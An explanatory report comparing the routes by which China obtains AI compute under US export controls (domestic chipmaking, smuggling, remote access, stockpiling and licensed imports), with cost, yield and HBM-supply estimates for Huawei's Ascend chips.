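# Making AI Chips at Home at a Loss versus Smuggling, Renting Abroad and Stockpiling: How a State under Export Controls Gets AI Compute

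## Which routes lead to AI compute under export controls?

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Export controls require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Chinese firms still get compute by making weaker chips at home, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in other countries and drawing on stocks from before the bans. In *AI chips*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent is in the United States.

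### What goes into an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a bare piece of silicon, known as a die, or the finished package. Epoch AI's report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, describes the package as having two main parts. The logic die does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds data and feeds it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of connections between them. Joining these parts is called packaging. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

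Very few companies can make these parts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the HBM. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and China cannot buy them. China's main chip factory operator, SMIC, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints one fine layer through several exposures. This technique, called multipatterning, lowers output and raises costs.

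Training a frontier model takes more arithmetic than one chip could finish in any useful time, so developers split the work among tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so the network and software connecting them matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Serving a model to the public also takes many chips, because there are millions of requests and each one occupies hardware. At the release price of $34,000 each, 30,000 H100s cost about $1 billion, not counting servers, buildings or power.

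### TPP and H100-equivalents

A bare count of chips is a poor guide to compute, since a new chip can do the work of many old ones. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead: a chip's peak trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

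1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Where a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, as the Georgetown University research center CSET explains.

Researchers more often count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is half an H100e. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, is 0.15 H100e, or roughly 2,400 TPP.

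The two units usually give the same ratios, because halving the bit length tends to double the speed. They diverge for chips that are unusually fast with very short numbers. Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it 54,000 TPP, or 3.4 times the H100's figure. Its ratio to the H100 is lower when only 8-bit operations are compared. Epoch AI uses TPP to convert chips in its comparison of Huawei with Nvidia but 8-bit operations in its sales data, so totals from the two do not match exactly. The published specifications can also be uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses a range equivalent to 0.28 to 0.40 H100e for Huawei's older Ascend 910B.

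The larger problem is that H100e leaves out other determinants of performance, most clearly memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. A model repeatedly reads its weights from memory as it writes an answer, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has high bandwidth, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count the country's chips, rates it as arguably better than an H100 for serving models, despite its rating of 0.15 H100e. The choice of measure also affects global totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

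Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies. The figure also leaves out reliability. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* points out that a breakdown during a large training run can be extremely costly. Smuggled Nvidia chips also carry a reliability risk because Nvidia will not service them. An H100e in a Huawei cluster or a smuggled one is therefore probably worth somewhat less than an H100e in a well-run data center abroad, but nobody has measured the difference well.

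### What the United States restricts

The rules come from an agency of the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They reach well beyond American factories, because they also cover foreign-made chips whose makers rely on US equipment or design software. In outline:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licenses for sending advanced AI chips, and many of the machines for making them, to China. The chip threshold combined 4,800 TPP with a test of how fast the chip communicates with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and stayed legal.
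- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. A data center chip now needed a license at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if it packed enough performance into each square millimeter. The rule added 43 countries, to hinder diversion, meaning the redirection of lawfully sold chips to a forbidden buyer. A companion rule revised the controls on machines.
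- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM and further kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- April 2025 onward: Washington required licenses for the H20, relented in July, and in January 2026 opened the way for some sales of the stronger H200.

### Four routes and a benchmark

Domestic production means that a company designs AI chips and has them made and assembled in its own country. Chips described as domestic can still contain many foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A banned company can get such dies through proxy fabrication, in which a front company places the order with a foreign factory. The supply of chips that depend on imported parts is only as secure as the supply of those parts.

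Smuggling involves diverting chips from a lawful supply chain, often through a shell company, and then reselling them to users in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses these two steps to estimate how much smuggling occurs. The resale is not a crime in China, so enforcement has to target the diversion, in the United States or in the countries the chips pass through. Most of the evidence comes from indictments and press investigations, and courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations.

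With remote access, a Chinese firm rents chips outside China over a network, either from a general cloud service or in a data center built for it. Firms rent because the law long treated owning chips and using them differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. But the same company could lawfully rent identical chips from an American or Singaporean owner. A rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), narrowed this gap by requiring licenses for chips in data centers that provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

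Stockpiling means buying before a ban takes effect and using the stock later. The stock may be finished chips, HBM, logic dies, machines or spare parts. The risk of stockpiling was one of the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for moving fast in 2022. BIS argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile components for supercomputers. Stockpiles are hard to count separately because they overlap with the other routes. A stockpiled chip bought lawfully in 2022 is also a legal import, and HBM that Huawei stored in 2024 is used two years later in a "domestic" Ascend chip.

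The benchmark for all four routes is licensed imports, meaning foreign AI chips that enter China lawfully because they fall below the thresholds or because the seller has a US license. They show what a Chinese buyer can get, and at what price, when neither government blocks the sale. The H20 was the main example for a time. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has also allowed case-by-case licenses for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, including the H200. Among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American users.

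ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025. It divided the total among legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and remote access, and did not count stockpiles separately. In its central estimates, each of the four routes supplied at least 15 percent. The total was about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the time. Without remote access, China's share falls to about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data.

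### When production is uneconomic, and for whom

Production is uneconomic when it would lose money at market prices and continues because the state pays for it or guarantees demand. Market prices here must mean the prices that would hold if buyers could import freely. Under export controls, the maker of a mediocre chip may report a large profit just because buyers cannot get anything better.

Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic. At the B300's price per operation, the Huawei chip would be worth only about $6,000. If it costs more than that to make, it is uneconomic as a source of arithmetic. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so whether the Huawei chip is uneconomic depends on the buyer's workload.

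A state can guarantee demand for its own chips without a subsidy. IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, expects China to create artificial demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reports that the government is actively encouraging buyers to choose domestic chips and projects that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market in 2026.

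A policy like this can suit the state and hurt its AI companies. A company wants to train a competitive model this year, and slow chips and immature software hold it back. The state can accept a few poor years in return for a supply that no foreign government controls. The H200 shows this difference. When Washington cleared it for sale in January 2026, Chinese customs agents received instructions to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central, and Beijing told firms to keep their Nvidia purchases to operations overseas. In April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Smuggling cases from the preceding two years strongly suggest that companies wanted American chips. So a low figure for licensed imports may reflect Beijing's choice as much as Washington's, and the mix of routes is better understood as the outcome of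 a bargain than as one actor's plan.

### Five tests

Cost per unit is the price of one H100e, including any subsidy. Chip prices usually exclude servers, networking and buildings, but cloud rental prices include them, so comparing the two requires an adjustment. Volume is how many H100e a route can supply in a year. Speed is the time from decision to working compute. It is short for chips already running in someone else's data center, but a new factory takes years. Quality covers what H100e omits, and whether the chips can work together in clusters large enough for training.

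The last test is how easily another state can cut off the route. Controls on machines or parts slow future supply but leave existing chips running. A foreign government can also end remote access to compute that a company already depends on.

| Route | Where the chips run | What another government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | At home | Withhold machines, HBM and foreign-made dies |
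| Smuggling | At home | Prosecute sellers and middlemen; press transit countries to inspect |
| Remote access | Abroad | Require licenses for the data centers, or have their owners end the service |
| Stockpiling | At home | Very little after delivery; a ban has to come before the purchase |
| Licensed imports | At home | Refuse new licenses or tighten the thresholds |

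## What does it cost to make AI chips without the best machines?

Multipatterning on DUV machines takes more machine time and spoils more chips, so every working die that SMIC makes for Huawei costs more. But the dies are a modest part of the cost of a finished AI chip, even under pessimistic assumptions. Memory costs more than the dies, and Chinese buyers pay far above the world price for much of it.

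### Why several exposures cost more than one

A factory builds dies in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern through a mask, and etches the pattern into the material below. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be. One DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometers apart, but the densest layers of a modern chip need half that spacing or less.

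The simplest solution is to print and etch every second line, then the rest. Each pass needs its own mask and has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometers. In a second method, self-aligned double patterning, the factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals. Two lines of film remain for each original line, which halves the spacing. Repeating these steps gives quadruple patterning. The self-aligned method avoids some alignment errors but adds rounds of coating and etching, as well as masks to cut the lines into useful shapes.

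For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor to see how SMIC makes chips without the best machines. SMIC made the processor on N+3, its most advanced process, which it also uses for the Ascend 950. The lines in the tightest wiring layer are 32.5 nanometers apart, which suggests quadruple patterning, and the next two layers appear to use double patterning. TSMC's N6 process fits almost as many transistors per square millimeter without any quadruple patterning in its wiring, so SMIC does more work to make an equivalent chip. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process to need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. Chinese research groups have considered using six masks for one layer of a 5 nm-class chip, according to the industry site SemiWiki.

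A machine that has to expose a layer four times finishes at most a quarter as many of those layers in a day. Every extra step also adds a chance that a stray particle or a misalignment will ruin a die.

The direct cost of the extra steps looks small. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, estimates that one additional patterning loop costs about $70 per wafer to run, plus $350 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafers a month, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Spread over five years of production, the equipment adds about $58 per wafer, so twenty extra loops would cost around $2,600 per wafer in total. This is only a rough guide to SMIC's costs because the estimate is for EUV loops. Applied Materials also had a reason to make the loops look expensive, since it was promoting a machine that removes them. Still, the estimate suggests that ruined dies and lost machine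 time cost SMIC more than the patterning itself.

### Wafer prices and yields

SMIC does not publish prices for its advanced wafers. In early 2024, three people close to Chinese chip designers gave the Financial Times what are now the most widely repeated figures. They put SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm prices 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, and its 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gave numbers for 5 nm wafers so similar that they may well come from the same conversations.

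The estimates for TSMC are better. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at $16,000 to $19,000, with a median of $17,500. A 50 percent markup on that median would bring SMIC's equivalent to about $26,000. A 7 nm wafer should cost less, since older processes are normally cheaper.

Yield estimates for Chinese AI chips are low and secondhand. In May 2025 the broker Mizuho put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at around 30 percent, according to TechNode (2025). Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reported that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI chip yields to reach 30 percent by the end of 2025, but it relied on a snippet posted on social media. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that also uses SMIC, Tom's Hardware reported about 20 percent. It is not always clear whether these figures count working dies or chips that also survived packaging, and the two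 can differ a lot.

### A worked example

If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any defect is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Bigger dies catch more defects, so their yield falls steeply. Epoch AI starts from a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm² and assumes that 70 percent of these dies work. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter, and the same density gives the yield of larger dies:

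- 400 mm²: exp(−4 × 0.26) ≈ 35 percent
- 800 mm²: exp(−8 × 0.26) ≈ 12 percent

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer has room for roughly 143 of these dies, excluding partial ones at the edge. About 50 work, which is enough for 25 chips.

Epoch AI's costing of an Nvidia chip uses a TSMC wafer price of $17,000. At 25 chips per wafer, the silicon costs $680 per chip, or 3 percent of an assumed selling price of $20,000. If the wafer price were three times as high, at $51,000, the silicon would cost $2,040 per chip, or 10 percent of the selling price. Tripling the price is far more than the reported markup, which allows for the possibility that SMIC sells its wafers below cost.

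Die size matters more than wafer price here. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm². At the same defect density, only 18 percent of these dies would work, and a wafer would yield seven chips, each with about $7,300 of silicon at the tripled wafer price. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason, since the 950 depends on SMIC, while the 910C relied heavily on dies from TSMC. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), by the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, also concludes that small dies and advanced packaging could make Chinese AI chips commercially viable.

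The 70 percent assumption could be wrong in either direction. If Mizuho's 30 percent refers to the 910C's dies, the defect density is about 0.18 and nearly half of the 400 mm² dies would work. But N+3 may have more defects than the older process SMIC used for the 137 mm² phone chip. At a 20 percent yield, a wafer gives 14 chips, and the silicon for each costs about $3,600 at the tripled price. That cost would reach half of the $20,000 selling price only if the yield dropped to about 7 percent. The formula also slightly underestimates how many large dies are usable, because real defects tend to cluster and a designer can sometimes switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip.

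### Adding memory and packaging

The better version of the chip, the Ascend 950DT, carries up to 144 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, roughly the international price in Epoch AI's estimates, the memory costs $2,160. The table below adds $1,100 for packaging, which is Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's B200, and an assumed $600 for the circuit board, power parts and testing. It also uses an assumed packaging yield of 80 percent, meaning that 80 percent of packages work. The dies and memory in a failed package are lost, so their cost has to be divided by 0.8.

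| Wafer price | Memory price per GB | Silicon per chip | Memory per chip | Total per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | $15 | $680 | $2,160 | $5,250 |
| $51,000 | $15 | $2,040 | $2,160 | $6,950 |
| $17,000 | $45 | $680 | $6,480 | $10,650 |
| $51,000 | $45 | $2,040 | $6,480 | $12,350 |

Tripling the price of the wafer adds $1,700 to the cost of the chip, while tripling the price of memory adds $5,400. The memory increase is plausible, since Chinese chip firms buy HBM on gray markets at several times what international buyers pay, according to *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), an AsiaAI.FYI newsletter item based on Taiwanese reporting. The totals leave out the cost of designing the chip, writing its software and connecting it to other chips.

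Nvidia's costs break down similarly. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory costs $2,900 per chip and the logic dies make up less than 15 percent of the total cost. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

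A state can cover the extra cost of making silicon quite cheaply. If SMIC's wafers really cost three times the market price, covering the difference for a million Ascend 950DTs would take about $1.7 billion, including packaging losses. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that a DUV model that ASML may still sell to China can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably better ones, if somebody covers the extra cost. But the state cannot easily buy more machines of the restricted kinds, or more HBM, which Patel and colleagues identify as the main limit on Huawei's output.

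Scarce manufacturing capacity also creates an opportunity cost, because a wafer that yields 25 Ascend chips could have yielded about 320 phone processors. Each AI chip therefore displaces roughly 13 phone processors. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave only a small share of its capacity to Ascend dies in 2025 because phone processors made better business sense. If Beijing has more AI chips made on the same machines, phone makers and their customers bear some of the cost.

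### Price is a poor guide to cost

The $20,000 price is Epoch AI's assumption, and market prices have since risen above it. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That was 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, and they attributed the increase to the cost of HBM. At this price, Huawei's gross margin would be about two-thirds even in the most expensive case in the table.

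Huawei may be collecting much less than that on average. It expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI estimates its output for the year at 1.5 million chips, which works out to $8,000 per chip. About half of these are the 950PR, which has cheaper memory and sold for around 80,000 yuan ($12,000) early in the year. Huawei may also be keeping some chips for its own cloud business, giving large customers discounts, or booking the revenue later. Whatever the reason, quoted prices are an unreliable guide to its profits. A 950DT that sold for $8,000 would lose money in both cases with expensive memory.

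A 950DT is worth about $6,000 at Nvidia's price for arithmetic, and only the cheapest case in the table is economic at that value. All of the cases are economic if the chip is valued at Nvidia's price for memory bandwidth instead.

But Nvidia's prices are far above its costs, with a gross margin of around 80 percent on the B200, so comparing the two companies' production costs is a fairer way to measure the drain on a country's resources. Nvidia spends about $6,400 to make a B200, which does five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT. On the assumptions in the table, Huawei spends four to ten times as much as Nvidia for the same amount of arithmetic.

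### Who pays

SMIC reports a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross margin rose to 29.9 percent and its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). By then, customers were bearing some of the cost. In August, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, had announced higher wafer prices because of AI demand, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

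These accounts, however, cover all of SMIC's business, which is mostly older, cheaper chips. The average 300 mm wafer brought in only about $2,300, so a loss on advanced wafers could easily go unnoticed in the total. The gross margin slipped to 19.2 percent at the end of 2025, a possible sign of such a loss. SMIC blamed depreciation, while the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low yields at 7 nm. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports both explanations without choosing between them. They are hard to separate because a machine depreciates at the same rate whether or not the dies it makes work.

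The subsidy is easier to see in SMIC's investment. The company spent $8.1 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, against sales of $9.3 billion, and its shareholders' share of profit in the last quarter of that year was $173 million. Private investors would rarely finance so much expansion for so little profit, but state investors do, partly by taking stakes in individual factories. In the third quarter of 2026, about a third of SMIC's profit went to outside shareholders in its subsidiaries.

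China's third national chip fund works in a similar way. The government set it up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion at the time. Patel and colleagues report that it has put $2 billion into CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The fund buys shares and hopes to get its money back, so the subsidy is only the return it gives up, which is much smaller than the fund itself. If it accepts a return five percentage points a year lower than a private investor would, it gives up about 17 billion yuan a year once fully invested, spread across the whole chip industry.

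Local governments add land, loans and tax breaks, for which there is no reliable public total. TrendForce describes central and local officials also pushing chipmakers to expand their advanced production, and Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its two best processes to a rival, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. SMIC's shareholders lose an advantage in that deal, and no subsidy figure would include that loss.

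Huawei itself spent about $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, Patel and colleagues estimate, which is close to its entire AI chip revenue for the following year. It can take that risk partly because it has a captive market. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders, and they have few alternatives with the H200 kept out of China. As a result, they pay higher prices for slower chips.

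### The cost of running them

Chips made with an older process use more electricity for the same work. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of phone processors, one of Apple's low-power cores was 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and drew 1 watt, while Huawei's drew 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Apple's designs, but much comes from TSMC's better process.

The gap is narrower among AI chips. The specifications in Epoch AI's sales data imply about 910 watts per H100e for Huawei's Ascend 910C, 700 for Nvidia's H100 and 475 for its B200. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of continuous use costs about $640 per H100e for the 910C and $330 for the B200, a difference of roughly $1,500 over five years. The 910C costs about $26,000 per H100e at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, so the extra electricity adds around 6 percent of the purchase price to Huawei's disadvantage.

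This calculation somewhat favors Huawei because it counts only the chips and assumes they run at peak speed. Weaker chips have to work together in larger groups. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with optical connections, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 with copper. The extra switches and optical parts draw power and break down more often. Software that leaves chips idle also raises the electricity used per useful operation.

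The state can also cover most of the electricity gap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips. On the figures above, halving the bill would lower the 910C's electricity cost to about $320 a year per H100e, almost exactly the B200's cost at full price.

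## How much compute can Chinese factories supply?

Subsidies can cover most of the extra cost of a Chinese AI chip, but they cannot quickly raise the number of chips. Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined peak compute of 880,000 H100s. This is less than 4 percent of the compute Nvidia will ship that year, and roughly two-fifths of Huawei's compute depends on foreign memory.

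### Huawei's output in 2026

In a model of Huawei's production published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has nearly seven times the peak compute. Nvidia's output comes to 23 million H100e, and even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's share of the compute reaches only 6 percent.

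To get the 2026 figure, Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and matched that memory to the chips that can use it. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and 0.76 for a 910C. Its total is slightly lower than Epoch AI's because of rounding.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
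| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or saved by earlier smuggling | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The 750,000 in the first row is a reported Huawei plan, so half of the total is a company target, not an independent count. The type of memory in these chips is also partly guesswork. Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and in a purported photograph of the chip the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Chinese press accounts relayed by TrendForce describe the memory as HBM that Huawei designed itself. As of late November, Huawei still had not named a source for the memory, according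 to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

A chip with slow memory can still be useful for the first of the two stages of serving a model. In that stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so memory speed matters less. In the second, decode, it writes the answer, and memory bandwidth is usually the limit. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale use and predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. The 950PR is the main reason Epoch AI's estimate is so much higher than theirs.

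### How much of it is domestic?

The 430,000 910Cs all use foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026, Huawei still had enough HBM stockpiled from before the US ban for 280,000 of them. Huawei used HBM smuggled in 2025 in that year's chips, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Chips with foreign memory, which also include the 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM, make up a third of Huawei's units and about 43 percent of its compute, while chips with Chinese HBM supply only 14 percent of the compute.

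Some of the 910Cs probably contain foreign logic dies too. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected Huawei to use them up by about the middle of 2026. TSMC maintains that it complied with export controls (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). The Ascend 950 should rely much more on dies from SMIC, so Huawei's dependence on foreign logic dies is falling faster than its dependence on foreign memory.

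The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In late August, CXMT was making HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two months later, it was still preparing for limited production, according to Reuters' sources cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Downing wrote that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of November 25. Some of those 950DTs will probably be delayed until 2027 or use memory from elsewhere. Without any of them, Huawei's 2026 total would be about 750,000 H100e.

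### Why memory runs out before silicon

SMIC can already make far more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. At the previous section's figure of 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, that rises to around 4,500 a month. Even at a 20 percent die yield, Huawei would need only about 8,000 a month.

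Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. The figures exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself. Citing the Financial Times, TrendForce reported in August 2025 that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, with two more to follow. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the logic dies available to it. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. They expected Huawei to make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips if it had to rely on Chinese HBM.

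HBM is hard to make because one chip needs so much of it. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT has four stacks of eight memory dies, and all 32 have to work alongside two logic dies. The factory makes the memory dies on wafers, thins them, drills vertical connections through them and bonds them into stacks. A crack or a bad bond in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

For CXMT's eight-layer stacks of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly:

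0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25 percent

Taller stacks are harder to assemble. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70 percent assembly yield for an eight-layer stack means that each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, a twelve-layer stack would have an assembly yield of 59 percent. Sources in Popa's report put CXMT's yield for HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

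CXMT also has commercial reasons to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary memory has earned higher margins since the memory shortage began. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues point out that the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM, but they expect CXMT to make much more HBM anyway because the government wants it to.

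So the memory bottleneck is partly a matter of choice. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers, although CXMT would first have to convert production lines and raise its yields. They report that in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Prices and shortages in 2026 also suggest that memory was the bottleneck. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese chip designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output.

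### What Chinese HBM alone could support

By the estimates of Wang and colleagues, CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, out of a capacity of 265,000. They expect this to grow to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028, when it would be a fifth of CXMT's capacity. Epoch AI turns these wafers into compute as follows:

1. It treats each figure as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.
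2. It applies yields to get the amount of working HBM.
3. It gives Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It adds the whole output of XMC, a smaller memory maker, which it sets at a tenth of CXMT's.
4. It divides Huawei's HBM by the memory in each chip and multiplies the number of chips by their H100e.

This estimate comes to just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's wide confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much. By this estimate, Huawei would not match its own 2026 output using only Chinese HBM until 2028. It could make more with chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory, but its published roadmap through 2029 includes no further designs with memory that slow.

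Better access to memory would not close the gap, because Nvidia gets more compute out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

- 2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, but the chip gap grows as Nvidia moves most of its production to a much stronger chip, the Rubin Ultra. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but then it would need more logic dies, and SMIC's wafer supply could become the bottleneck. In September 2026 Huawei moved up the planned release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

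Huawei does better if we count memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. On that measure, its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

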